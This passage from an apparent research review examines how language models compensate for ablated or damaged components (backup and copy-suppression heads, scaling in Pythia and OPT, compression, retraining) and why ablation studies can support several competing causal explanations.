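*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* makes this comparison on the Mary and John task, with an equation that splits up the compensation:

H = D − R − B − N

- H is the output harm, the fall in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name.
- D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads have lost.
- R is released suppression, the amount by which the copy-suppression heads now oppose the right name less.
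- B is the net backup response, the change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- N is the effect of the final normalisation.

Compensation, as defined earlier, is D − H. The researchers calculate N as the remainder after the other terms, so the equation always balances and the evidence comes from the sizes of the terms. When A is removed from the three-unit network at x = 1, D is 2, R is 0.125 (from unit C), the backup response is 1.5 (from unit B) and N is 0, which leaves a harm of 0.375.

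In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads normally take 0.41 logits off the answer, about 9% of the logit difference. Setting the ten strongest retrieval heads to zero released 0.32 of this. The backup response added 0.51 and normalisation 0.14, bringing total compensation to 0.97 logits. The release could not grow much further, and once twenty or more heads were removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. Even with the most heads removed, the right name still scored higher on average, although without compensation the wrong name would have been ahead.

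### Equal losses in small and large models

The Pythia models can be compared by size because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. They also perform similarly well on this task, with at least 99% accuracy and logit differences of 3.95 to 5.05. The researchers removed retrieval heads in steps and interpolated to the point where each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, so its output was slightly better than before the damage. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12 logits, so its output fell by 0.38.

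Much of this difference comes from release. The intact 410M model has about 1.1 logits of standing suppression, a quarter of its logit difference, while the 12B model has 0.2 logits, or 5%. After release, 27% of the loss remained in the 410M model and nearly 90% in the 12B model.

A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and a loss of about 0.8 logits. The researchers had chosen the heads and the strength of the damage on other prompts. The values are in logits, apart from the last column:

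| Model | D | R | B | N | H | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The share restored drops sharply between the 1.4B and 2.8B models instead of declining steadily as size increases. The three smaller models all compensate fully, but the 410M model does so mainly through release, while the 1B and 1.4B models do so almost entirely through other heads.

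The copy-suppression heads in the 1B model did not reduce their suppression, although they were able to. A single backup head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from other heads in that model. Freezing it at its intact output raised the harm by only 0.10 logits, but freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised it by another 0.94. The backup head probably restores the signal for the right name, so the copy-suppression heads continue to oppose that signal, but they ease off when the backup head cannot respond. A small R in one experiment may therefore mean only that another component responded first.

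The larger models have useful backups too. In the 12B model, freezing the 34 most responsive heads raised the harm by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the heads outside the damaged and copy-suppression groups was only 0.07. In the 2.8B model, freezing both the backups and the suppressors raised the harm to 1.77, twice the direct contribution the model had lost. Some remaining components must therefore have changed for the worse. They may have depended on the removed heads, and B combines such losses with any gains elsewhere. The larger models may thus respond quite strongly while more of the response cancels out. The researchers leave this possibility for future work.

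These results are too narrow to establish a general law, since they come from one retrieval task and from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Only one model of each size was trained, so the error estimates cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Size is also confounded with the amount of training per parameter. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the 12B model had about 1/29 as many tokens per parameter as the 410M model.

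The result partly replicates in OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. Across four models from 125M to 6.7B parameters, the part of a 0.5-logit loss that remained after release grew with model size. In the largest, the suppressors made the loss slightly worse. But this comparison leaves out the backup response, and OPT-6.7B still compensated substantially in tests that did not match the size of the loss. The OPT results are therefore stronger evidence for a decline in release than for a decline in compensation as a whole.

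### Quantisation and pruning

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and compression can damage the same heads as an ablation. One compression method, quantisation, rounds the weights to a small set of values. The researchers rounded the attention weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers and aimed for a loss of 0.5 logits in each model. The 1.4B and 2.8B models never lost that much, so for those two they used the settings that gave the largest loss.

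The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In OPT it rose from 41% at 125M to 98% at 6.7B. This comparison measures the final harm, which the earlier OPT comparison did not, so it is better evidence that the larger OPT models compensate less.

The type of damage also matters within a single model. Pythia-410M restored 110% of a loss of about 0.5 logits after ablation, but only 45% of a similar loss after quantisation. Quantised heads still write a distorted signal, and later heads may respond less to a distorted signal than to a missing one. But in a separate test with deliberately poor rounding, the same model restored 68% of a 1.70-logit loss, so neither the size of the loss nor the number of bits is enough to predict the response.

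Pruning removes parts of the model. The researchers zeroed half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model, chosen either at random or to include as many of the ten strongest retrieval heads as possible (the "unlucky" selections). Compensation for the unlucky selections stayed positive but declined as model size increased, while compensation for the random selections varied around zero with no clear trend. Pruning half the heads can remove the backups along with the heads they would replace, so a targeted ablation may overstate how well a model compensates for pruning.

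Both tests deliberately left the copy-suppression heads intact, which practical compression would not do. Still, a compression method that seems harmless in a small model may harm a large one, because the rest of the small model can offset damage that would otherwise lower its score.

### Why compensation might develop

Models don't lose components in ordinary use, so it is unclear why training would make them able to compensate for such a loss. Dropout cannot fully explain it, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensated. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that tolerate the break. They call this "natural dropout".

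Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link dropout to less opposition between neighbouring layers, because they found no opposition in GPT-2 or Phi, both of which include dropout. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found weak opposition in Phi-3-mini after subtracting the part of each layer's output that all tokens share. Dropout therefore doesn't explain the presence of compensation or the absence of opposition very well.

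#### Iterative refinement

Rushing and Nanda discuss the possibility that each layer takes in a rough version of the final prediction and tends to reduce the remaining error. A later head would then do a job, such as providing the cue that a name is needed, only if an earlier head had not done it. Compensation would be a by-product of how the model normally works.

This account predicts that heads in different layers have overlapping abilities, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, and that a head contributes less when its own output is already present in its input, as the head in GPT-2 medium did. But Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contributed more, which error reduction does not obviously explain. They point out that some jobs may be too basic or too complex for several layers to share. In the circuit for the Mary and John task, for example, specialised heads steer the Name Movers,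 and later heads could not easily take over such a chain of steps.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads and left it in place for the rest of the network. The copy-suppression heads opposed the answer less, as expected, but the backup heads hardly responded. If the missing output itself triggered the backup heads, they should have taken over. The trigger may instead reach them through other components.

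Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, could show whether backups appear once several heads have learned the same job. The available checkpoint studies have not tracked backups this way.

#### Correcting an overshoot

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* proposes that smaller models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and then correct the excess. The researchers looked for this overshoot by applying the logit lens after every layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the average difference between the two names rose above its final value and then fell. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the output.

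If this explanation is right, suppression should develop along with the overshoot during training, and models with less overshoot should have less suppression to release. The researchers examined ten checkpoints each of the 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. Standing suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. The two often grew, levelled off or declined together, and sometimes both remained weak. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not intervene on training, so a third factor could have driven both.

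The overshoot also depends on the metric. When the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens rather than the wrong name, the average score peaked at the final layer in all six models. Part of the apparent fall came from normalising each layer's state separately. The pattern across sizes fits the explanation only partly, because the 2.8B model overshot but restored less than half of its loss in the second experiment. Even if the explanation is right about suppression, it leaves open why backup heads exist.

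*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) supports the idea that copying develops before its correction. The study followed Pythia models through training on the Mary and John task. Early on, the models gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M favored the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its general text prediction was still improving. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, "John". Replacing their outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80 in the four models tested.

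In the fully trained 160M model, another head lowers the logit of the repeated name. At step 2,000, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" and had almost no direct effect on that name. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the final weights of the corresponding heads into early versions of the 160M, 410M and 1B models, which recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement expected from the rest of training. These heads lower the logit of the wrong name, so they are not the copy-suppression heads that supply R. The experiment shows that correction can develop after copying, but not that it develops to make the model robust.

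#### Opposition as a side effect of training

Some opposition may grow for reasons unrelated to any particular error. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers in OLMo 7B at 5% of training, but it was visible by 21% and kept strengthening. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the underlying damping in OLMo-1B grew from 0.004 after 2 billion tokens to 0.304 after 3 trillion, while co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175.

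A network can thus acquire more opposition to release without training on damaged components. The gate function accounts for much of it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained models with 51 million parameters from scratch and removed the negative part of the gate function in some. Those models had 32% as much damping as the others but predicted text equally well, within the precision of the test. This suggests that much of the damping was unnecessary at that scale, although none of these small models developed net opposition between layers.

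Later fine-tuning is also unlikely to be the main source, because Ahmad and colleagues found similar downstream responses in the base versions of their four instruction-tuned models.

The checkpoint studies mostly describe opposition in intact models. To learn when compensation develops, researchers would need to remove a direct contribution of the same size at successive checkpoints and measure how much of it the network restores. That could show, for example, whether backup heads develop before or after suppression.

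### Larger and newer models

The largest model in these measurements of compensation is Pythia-12B, and the newest models are from 2024. A brief literature search found no measurement of how much of a lost contribution reaches the output in larger models or in models released in 2025 or 2026.

The closest evidence is indirect. Dam and Gopalakrishnan included gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 2025 mixture-of-experts model. Its MLPs did not damp the previous layer's output (−0.013), and neighbouring layers reinforced each other. Removing a layer from this model might therefore remove less damping than in many earlier models, but the model could still have backup heads or copy-suppression heads. The search that found no animacy backups covered two other 2025 models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, but only for one behaviour.

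## Recovery during generation and after retraining

The compensation measured so far occurs within a single forward pass, with the network's weights fixed. In GPT-2 small, for example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the backup heads' output grows steadily as an experimenter reduces the output of the Name Mover heads, and is 15% larger once the Name Movers are fully ablated.

A network can also recover over hundreds of generated tokens or thousands of training steps, but this recovery reveals little about how it compensates immediately. In an extreme case from *Small LLMs* (2026), pruning half of a language model raised its perplexity on web text to about 24,700, so it predicted the next token about as well as a random guess among 24,700 options. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it performed about as well as models that other methods had pruned by the same amount. Someone who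 saw only the retrained model might have concluded that it had good backups, although it had hardly worked before retraining.

### Returning to the topic under steering

In their steering study, McKenzie and colleagues asked five language models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. While a model wrote, they added a direction for an unrelated topic to its residual stream at every token. They took these directions from the features (which they call latents) of a sparse autoencoder, and set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the text explicitly started again.

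Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. In one response, the model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability, but included a stray reference to a law of optics. The other four models recovered in fewer than 1% of responses.

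Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Steering with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on the autoencoder.

A steered model also reads its own off-topic text, which might trigger a restart by itself. To test this, the researchers gave off-topic openings from steered responses to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases and improved in about 95% of those. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of responses to the same questions, and improved about half the time. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even if the model does not detect the steering itself.

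To study how the model stays on topic after a restart, the researchers compared the relevance of the steered model's text in three situations for 447 recoveries. The text scored 8.7 with no earlier text to continue from, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage of matched length written without steering, and 54.5 when it was the model's own text after the correction. On-topic context thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal response to the steering, or the words of the correction might be a better context than an ordinary passage. Selection may also contribute, because an episode counts as a recovery only if the later attempt was better, while the other continuations did not have to pass that test.

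#### The 26 latents

To look for components involved in restarting, McKenzie and colleagues paired the model's answers with the wrong questions. They found 26 latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Setting all 26 to zero reduced repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. Removing random latents with similar activity instead gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, within the error of the original 3.8%. On 20 new questions, removing some or all of the 26 latents reduced recoveries by 30% to 45%.

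This is good evidence that signals through these latents help cause restarts. But three quarters of the repeated attempts remained, so other routes must exist. About half of the latents were more active on matched answers, and removing either half reduced recoveries by a similar amount, so the latents don't look like a simple off-topic detector.

The experiment does not show which components drive the latents, or whether the latents respond to the steering or to the text. If the model were fed identical text with and without steering, any difference in the latents would come from the steering. Setting the latents to their unsteered values in the steered run would then show whether that difference affects the restart. Path patching into the latents could trace which components drive them.

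The count of explicit restarts also misses any model that drifts back to the topic without comment. The researchers tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but they did not rely on it because it gave its top-scoring samples an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a human gave the same samples 3.3. Smaller models may therefore be able to recover even though their rates of explicit restarts are low. A restart also doesn't show that a model can recover well. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise.

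#### Separating reading from writing

An ablation maintained throughout generation affects both how the model processes the prompt and how it generates the answer. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) separates these effects by restoring the ablated heads' original outputs on the prompt but keeping the heads ablated during the answer. Over 54 sets of ablated heads, the models answered a median of 4 of 15 questions correctly with the full ablation, 8 with this partial restoration and 8.5 when intact. Most of the damage therefore occurred while the models processed the prompt.

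Feeding a model's output back into it can also make damage worse. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a reasoning model that had lost three quarters of its experts and repeated itself word for word until it reached the token limit. Measuring only the next token could miss such a failure, and would miss a recovery several sentences later.

### Concepts that return after pruning

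Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, examined recovery when the weights can change. They used three small models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915.

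After retraining, the neurons that responded most strongly to place names were in different layers. Adjusted for the number of surviving neurons, the last layer's share fell from 22% to 9%, and the share of the layer two before it rose from 14% to 20%. Many of the new place-name neurons had responded to related words before retraining. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", among other words, and later also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

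This shows that surviving neurons can acquire a removed concept, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the recovery. The study located the concept by measuring neurons' activity, and a neuron can respond to place names without affecting the labels. The study also scored neurons by rank, so removing the top neurons moves the survivors up even if their responses stay the same. Ablating the new place-name neurons would test whether the model uses them.

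In DistilGPT2, removing the supposed place-name neurons lowered F1 less (from 0.434 to 0.385) than removing random neurons did (from 0.443 to 0.219). After eight epochs of retraining, the model without the place-name neurons scored 0.507, above its original score. But the original had trained for only three epochs, so eight more might have improved it just as much without any neurons removed. Lo and colleagues' comparison of the retrained models with the original therefore cannot separate recovery from ordinary learning.

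### Four networks to compare

Separating them requires four versions of the network:

1. the intact network
2. the damaged network before any retraining
3. the damaged network after retraining
4. the intact network after the same extra training

Comparing the first two shows the immediate damage and any compensation at fixed weights. Comparing the second and third shows everything that changed during retraining, and the fourth shows how much of that might have happened anyway. The experimenter has to map all four with the same interventions, since differences caused by the method could otherwise be mistaken for changes in the network.

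Suppose ablating a possible replacement component lowers the output by these invented amounts:

| Network | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.1 |
| Damaged | 0.4 |
| Damaged and retrained | 1.0 |
| Intact with the same training | 0.6 |

The component's importance rose by 0.3 as soon as the damage occurred. Retraining raised it by another 0.6 in the damaged network but also by 0.5 in the intact one, so only 0.1 of the later increase is specific to the damage. Without the retrained intact network for comparison, the whole 0.6 would look like reorganisation. The subtraction is only a first estimate because the effects may not be additive, particularly when one network performs so badly that an ablation can do little further harm.

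Undamaged networks reorganise during training. In a model with 14 million parameters, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that early in training, ablating one attention head impaired the use of context to interpret ambiguous words, while later in training, ablating a different head did. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed the circuit for the Mary and John task in OLMo-2-1B. The circuit's necessity, a measure of the harm from ablating it, was 50% to 70% for most of training but only 9% to 13% after the final stage. If someone had damaged this model just before that stage, they could easily have attributed the drop to the damage.

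The two retrained networks need the same data, number of steps and training settings. Each also needs several runs, because chance can affect the results as much as damage does. *FreeSolo* (2026) tests models with pruned attention, which skips part of the earlier text, and continues to train some unchanged models for the same number of steps. On one retrieval task, a model trained with pruning scored 82% and its unpruned counterpart scored 74%. With another random seed, accuracy declined even without pruning. Each score came from 50 prompts, so the 8-point difference is only four answers.

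### Restored parts, new locations and new methods

Suppose someone sets A's weight to zero in the three-unit network and retrains it on x = 1 until the output returns to 1.5. Any of these changes would be enough:

| Change during retraining | y at x = 1 | y at x = 2 | y at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regains its weight of 2 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| B's factor rises from 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| C's factor goes from −0.25 to 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
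| The output gains a constant 0.375 | 1.5 | 2.625 | 0.375 |

The first change restores the old component and matches the original network on every input. The second moves that component's function to B, at least for positive inputs. The third removes C's opposing effect, and the fourth is a new method that works only on the inputs the network was trained on. Testing new inputs distinguishes some of these cases, but telling the second from the third requires an intervention. Setting C to zero raises the output at x = 1 from 1.5 to 2 if B's factor has grown, and leaves it unchanged if C has already lost its influence.

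#### Evidence for restoration

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) followed up the work of Lo and colleagues with experiments on GPT-2 small in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They damaged the model by training it on Mary and John sentences with wrong endings. Training on sentences that ended with the repeated name lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs, and a Name Mover Head began to support the wrong name. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original circuit, and the same head copied the right name again, more strongly than before the damage.

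They had also trained the intact model on correct sentences. Three epochs of this training raised its logit difference to 11.56 and strengthened the original heads too, so the extra strength after recovery need not be a response to damage. One backup head's direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8, and it behaved like a Name Mover even though the Name Movers were still in place. So a backup head taking a leading role after retraining does not prove that it is compensating for damage.

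The damage in this study altered the old heads but left them in place, so retraining was probably more likely to restore them than it would have been after pruning. If the experimenter keeps a component at zero, retraining cannot restore it, and any recovery must have another explanation.

Chhabra and colleagues also used cross-model activation patching, which runs the same prompt through two versions of a model and copies an activation from one into the other. If a retrained component has regained its old function, its activation should work in the original model. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the two versions may represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream.

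A network can also retain structure from earlier training after its performance on the original task has collapsed. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. After one model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what it scored when the audio was shuffled. Yet when the researchers retrained it on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French. The second comparison shows that the advantage did not come merely from having learned two languages.

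To locate the source of the advantage, the researchers exchanged layers between models with and without early German, then let the transplanted layers adapt briefly to their new network to reduce any mismatch in representation. The advantage shrank most when they exchanged the earliest layers. Faster relearning thus suggests that useful structure has survived, and a transplant can show where it is, but neither shows that the final model uses it in the same way as before.

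#### Evidence for a new location or method

To show that a function has moved, researchers need to find a component whose removal does more harm in the damaged and retrained network than in an intact network given the same training. The new component should also carry the same information as the old one. For example, changing "Mary" to another name should change its output accordingly, and later components should depend on that output. If the steps differ, the network may have learned a new method. Testing it on inputs where the old and new methods would give different answers can help determine which one it uses.

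Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Sumanathilaka (2026) found that pruning MLP neurons can leave a circuit's structure intact but make it favour wrong answers. He warns that redundant computation may hide such damage until the inputs change or the model is trained further.

The location of a repair may also depend on which components the researchers allowed to change. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) repairs pruned models through their attention heads, partly because heads have more specialised roles than MLP layers. Recovery by this method would not show that those heads had performed the lost function before pruning.

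### Holding components fixed during training

Researchers can also study replacement by intervening while a network learns. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by clamping chosen activations, or holding them at set values, throughout training. Their transformers had two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input contained two labeled images, followed by a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels changed from input to input, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label.

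After ordinary training, the second layer had several induction heads. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together did about as well when it was removed. The researchers then trained new networks with only one head active in that layer from the start. Every head could learn the task, though more slowly than the full set. This means each head in the full network could perform the same function as the others, and having several made learning faster.

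Clamping also showed why induction appears suddenly. It needs one part to carry information forward from the preceding token, a second to find the match and a third to copy the label. Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a product. If three numbers a, b and c must multiply to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)², then a learns at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc

When all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Clamping b and c at 1 raises it about 90-fold, to 0.9. Each part learns slowly until the others work, so performance stays flat and then rises quickly. In the transformers, the third part learned much more smoothly when the other two were supplied already working.

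Because these networks learned from scratch, the experiment shows which heads could take over, but not which ones would do so after damage. The same technique would also work on a damaged network. Clamping a deleted component to zero during retraining would prevent the network from relearning it, and supplying the missing parts one at a time would show which one's absence was delaying recovery.

### A model that edits damaged weights

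A model's weights can be changed without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) reported that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model repaired a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one MLP layer's output matrix with random numbers about 200 times as large as the matrix's usual variation. The undamaged model could inspect the copy's weights, run it on practice problems and write new values with code. It was told only that some values were corrupt, and it could not use gradients or read the original weights.

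The repair, which did not restore the original values, raised the copy's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 0% to 33%. On six sets of image problems not used in the repair, the copy regained 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

An intact network diagnosed the fault and changed the damaged copy's parameters. The damaged copy did not repair itself, unlike the recovering injured animal to which Fan and colleagues compare it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of immediate compensation, or of what the copy would have learned through retraining.

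It does show that a network can regain much of its performance without regaining its old weights. The enormous random values would have added a strong false signal to the residual stream, so removing that signal may have mattered more than finding good replacements. Setting the eight rows to zero would help test this, because it removes the false signal without supplying replacements.

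## When different causal explanations fit the same results

With full access to a network, researchers can find out what happens after any particular intervention. An explanation is much shorter than a list of those results, for example that three attention heads copy the name and eight others can replace them. Several explanations may fit every result so far, and sometimes every result that a given kind of experiment could produce.

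### Causes that an ablation can miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces part of the problem to the idea of causation behind ablation. Under the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition, event B depends causally on event A if B happens when A does and would not have happened without A. Ablation tests the second condition, which can fail even when A is a genuine cause of B.

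Preemption is one such case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the breakage does not depend on her throw even though her rock caused it. Backup heads play the same role as Billy's rock. If the backup is complete, single ablations miss both the active cause and the backup, unless the experimenter also measures direct effects. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the active cause and miss only the backup, which is true if the backup is incomplete.

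In overdetermination, which is again the OR relation, the rocks hit the bottle together and either would have been enough. Unlike preemption, it involves no compensation, because neither cause changes when the other is removed. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of similar causes usually add up, so each cause can still be detected individually. Chen and colleagues have since reported OR relations in language models, though they count an input as redundant if removing it has a negligible effect, even if that effect is not zero.

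Even when each event in a chain causally depends on the one before it, the last may also not depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Complete compensation has the same structure. If the factor in B's formula were 1 instead of 0.75, removing A at x = 1 would raise B from 0 to 2 and leave y at 1.5. B would depend on A, and y would depend on B once A is removed, but y would not depend on A.

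Even when a circuit diagram is right about every link in a chain of three components, readers can therefore wrongly conclude that the last component depends on the first. The last does depend on the first if every path between them passes through the middle component and the first can produce every value of the middle one. Mueller expects this to be rare for single neurons or attention heads.

Keeping only components that affect the output causes the opposite problem. An earlier study traced how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with "4" and found a circuit in which nothing led into the feature for succession. Mueller repeated the search, targeting that feature's activation instead of the model's output. The new circuit led from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also included features for citations, which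 may have had more to do with the sample of text than with counting.

### Necessary, sufficient and important

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the candidates are ablated. Its importance is the size of its contribution. Suppose the three-unit network succeeds at x = 1 whenever y is at least 1:

| Component | Output without it | Output with it alone |
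|---|---|---|
| A | 1.125 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 |

A and B are each sufficient for success. Neither is necessary on its own, but removing both causes failure. C is neither sufficient nor necessary, yet removing it changes the output more than removing A does. If success required an output of 1.2, A would become necessary even though the network had not changed.

The smallest circuit sufficient for a behaviour can also differ from the smallest circuit whose removal destroys it. Chen and colleagues show that a sufficient circuit needs every input of an AND relation but only one input of an OR relation. Destroying the behaviour requires removing every input of the OR relation but only one input of the AND relation. A network with one relation of each kind, each with two inputs, therefore has two smallest circuits of each type, and all four are correct.

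Even a strong effect may reveal little about what a component does. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that helped it choose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting them to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons also mattered on new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but they showed no sign of carrying information about which capital was right.

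Neuropsychologists compare tasks to find out whether a lesion has a specific effect. In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs performance on one task but not another. Suppose ablating attention head P impairs the Mary and John task but not subject-verb agreement. P may serve only the first task, or the second task may be easier. If ablating another head, Q, has the reverse effect, the two results form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty alone can't explain.

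Compensation could still explain a double dissociation. Heads P and Q might both serve both tasks, with a backup for P only in the agreement task and a backup for Q only in the name task. The double dissociation shows that the tasks respond differently to the two ablations, but not that each task has its own mechanism. The circuits for different tasks may also overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of large components consisted mostly of the same MLP layers across tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples of the same task.

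### Lesions in a machine whose design is known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip. In an accurate simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the other 385 stopped only one game when removed.

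A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude from the lesion results that it had a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor, which together would form a double dissociation. But the transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. Although the lesion results were correct, they did not reveal how the chip works.

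Other methods had similar trouble. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Jonas and Kording's lesions of the chip were as precise as any ablation of a neural network, and the researchers had complete data, so crude tools and missing recordings can't explain why they failed to work out what the parts did. But they only removed parts and checked whether a game started. In a neural network, researchers can also set a component's inputs to chosen values and see what it computes. The same approach could identify an adder on the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that searching for one might work if researchers understood binary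 encoding and could control a small region's inputs and outputs, though they would first have to suspect that the chip adds. The study is therefore a strong warning against inferring function from lesions, but weaker evidence about experiments that edit activations to test a definite hypothesis. The comparison is also limited because a trained network may lack the clearly separated modules of a designed chip.

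### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many hypotheses can pass such tests in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit fitted the activations, or about 45,500 in all.

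They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might implement them. To test a match, they swapped the supposed internal values between inputs and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The total exaggerates the disagreement, because adding one useless connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so it is an easy test to pass. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid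 circuits.

#### Evidence from language models

Yavuz ran this kind of exhaustive test on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question asked for the villain opposing the main character of *The Lion King*. Answering "Scar" requires first identifying the main character, Simba. For each such question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the final one.

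Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This was more common when the original preference was weaker (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so the alternative subsets need not be backups for each other. When the original preference is weak, several different sets of neurons can each have enough effect to change it.

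Findings differ on whether alternative circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input statistics in Pythia models produced circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The choice between circuits may matter little if they are interchangeable, but otherwise two researchers who both follow reasonable procedures may give conflicting advice about how to change the model.

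#### Claims narrow enough to settle

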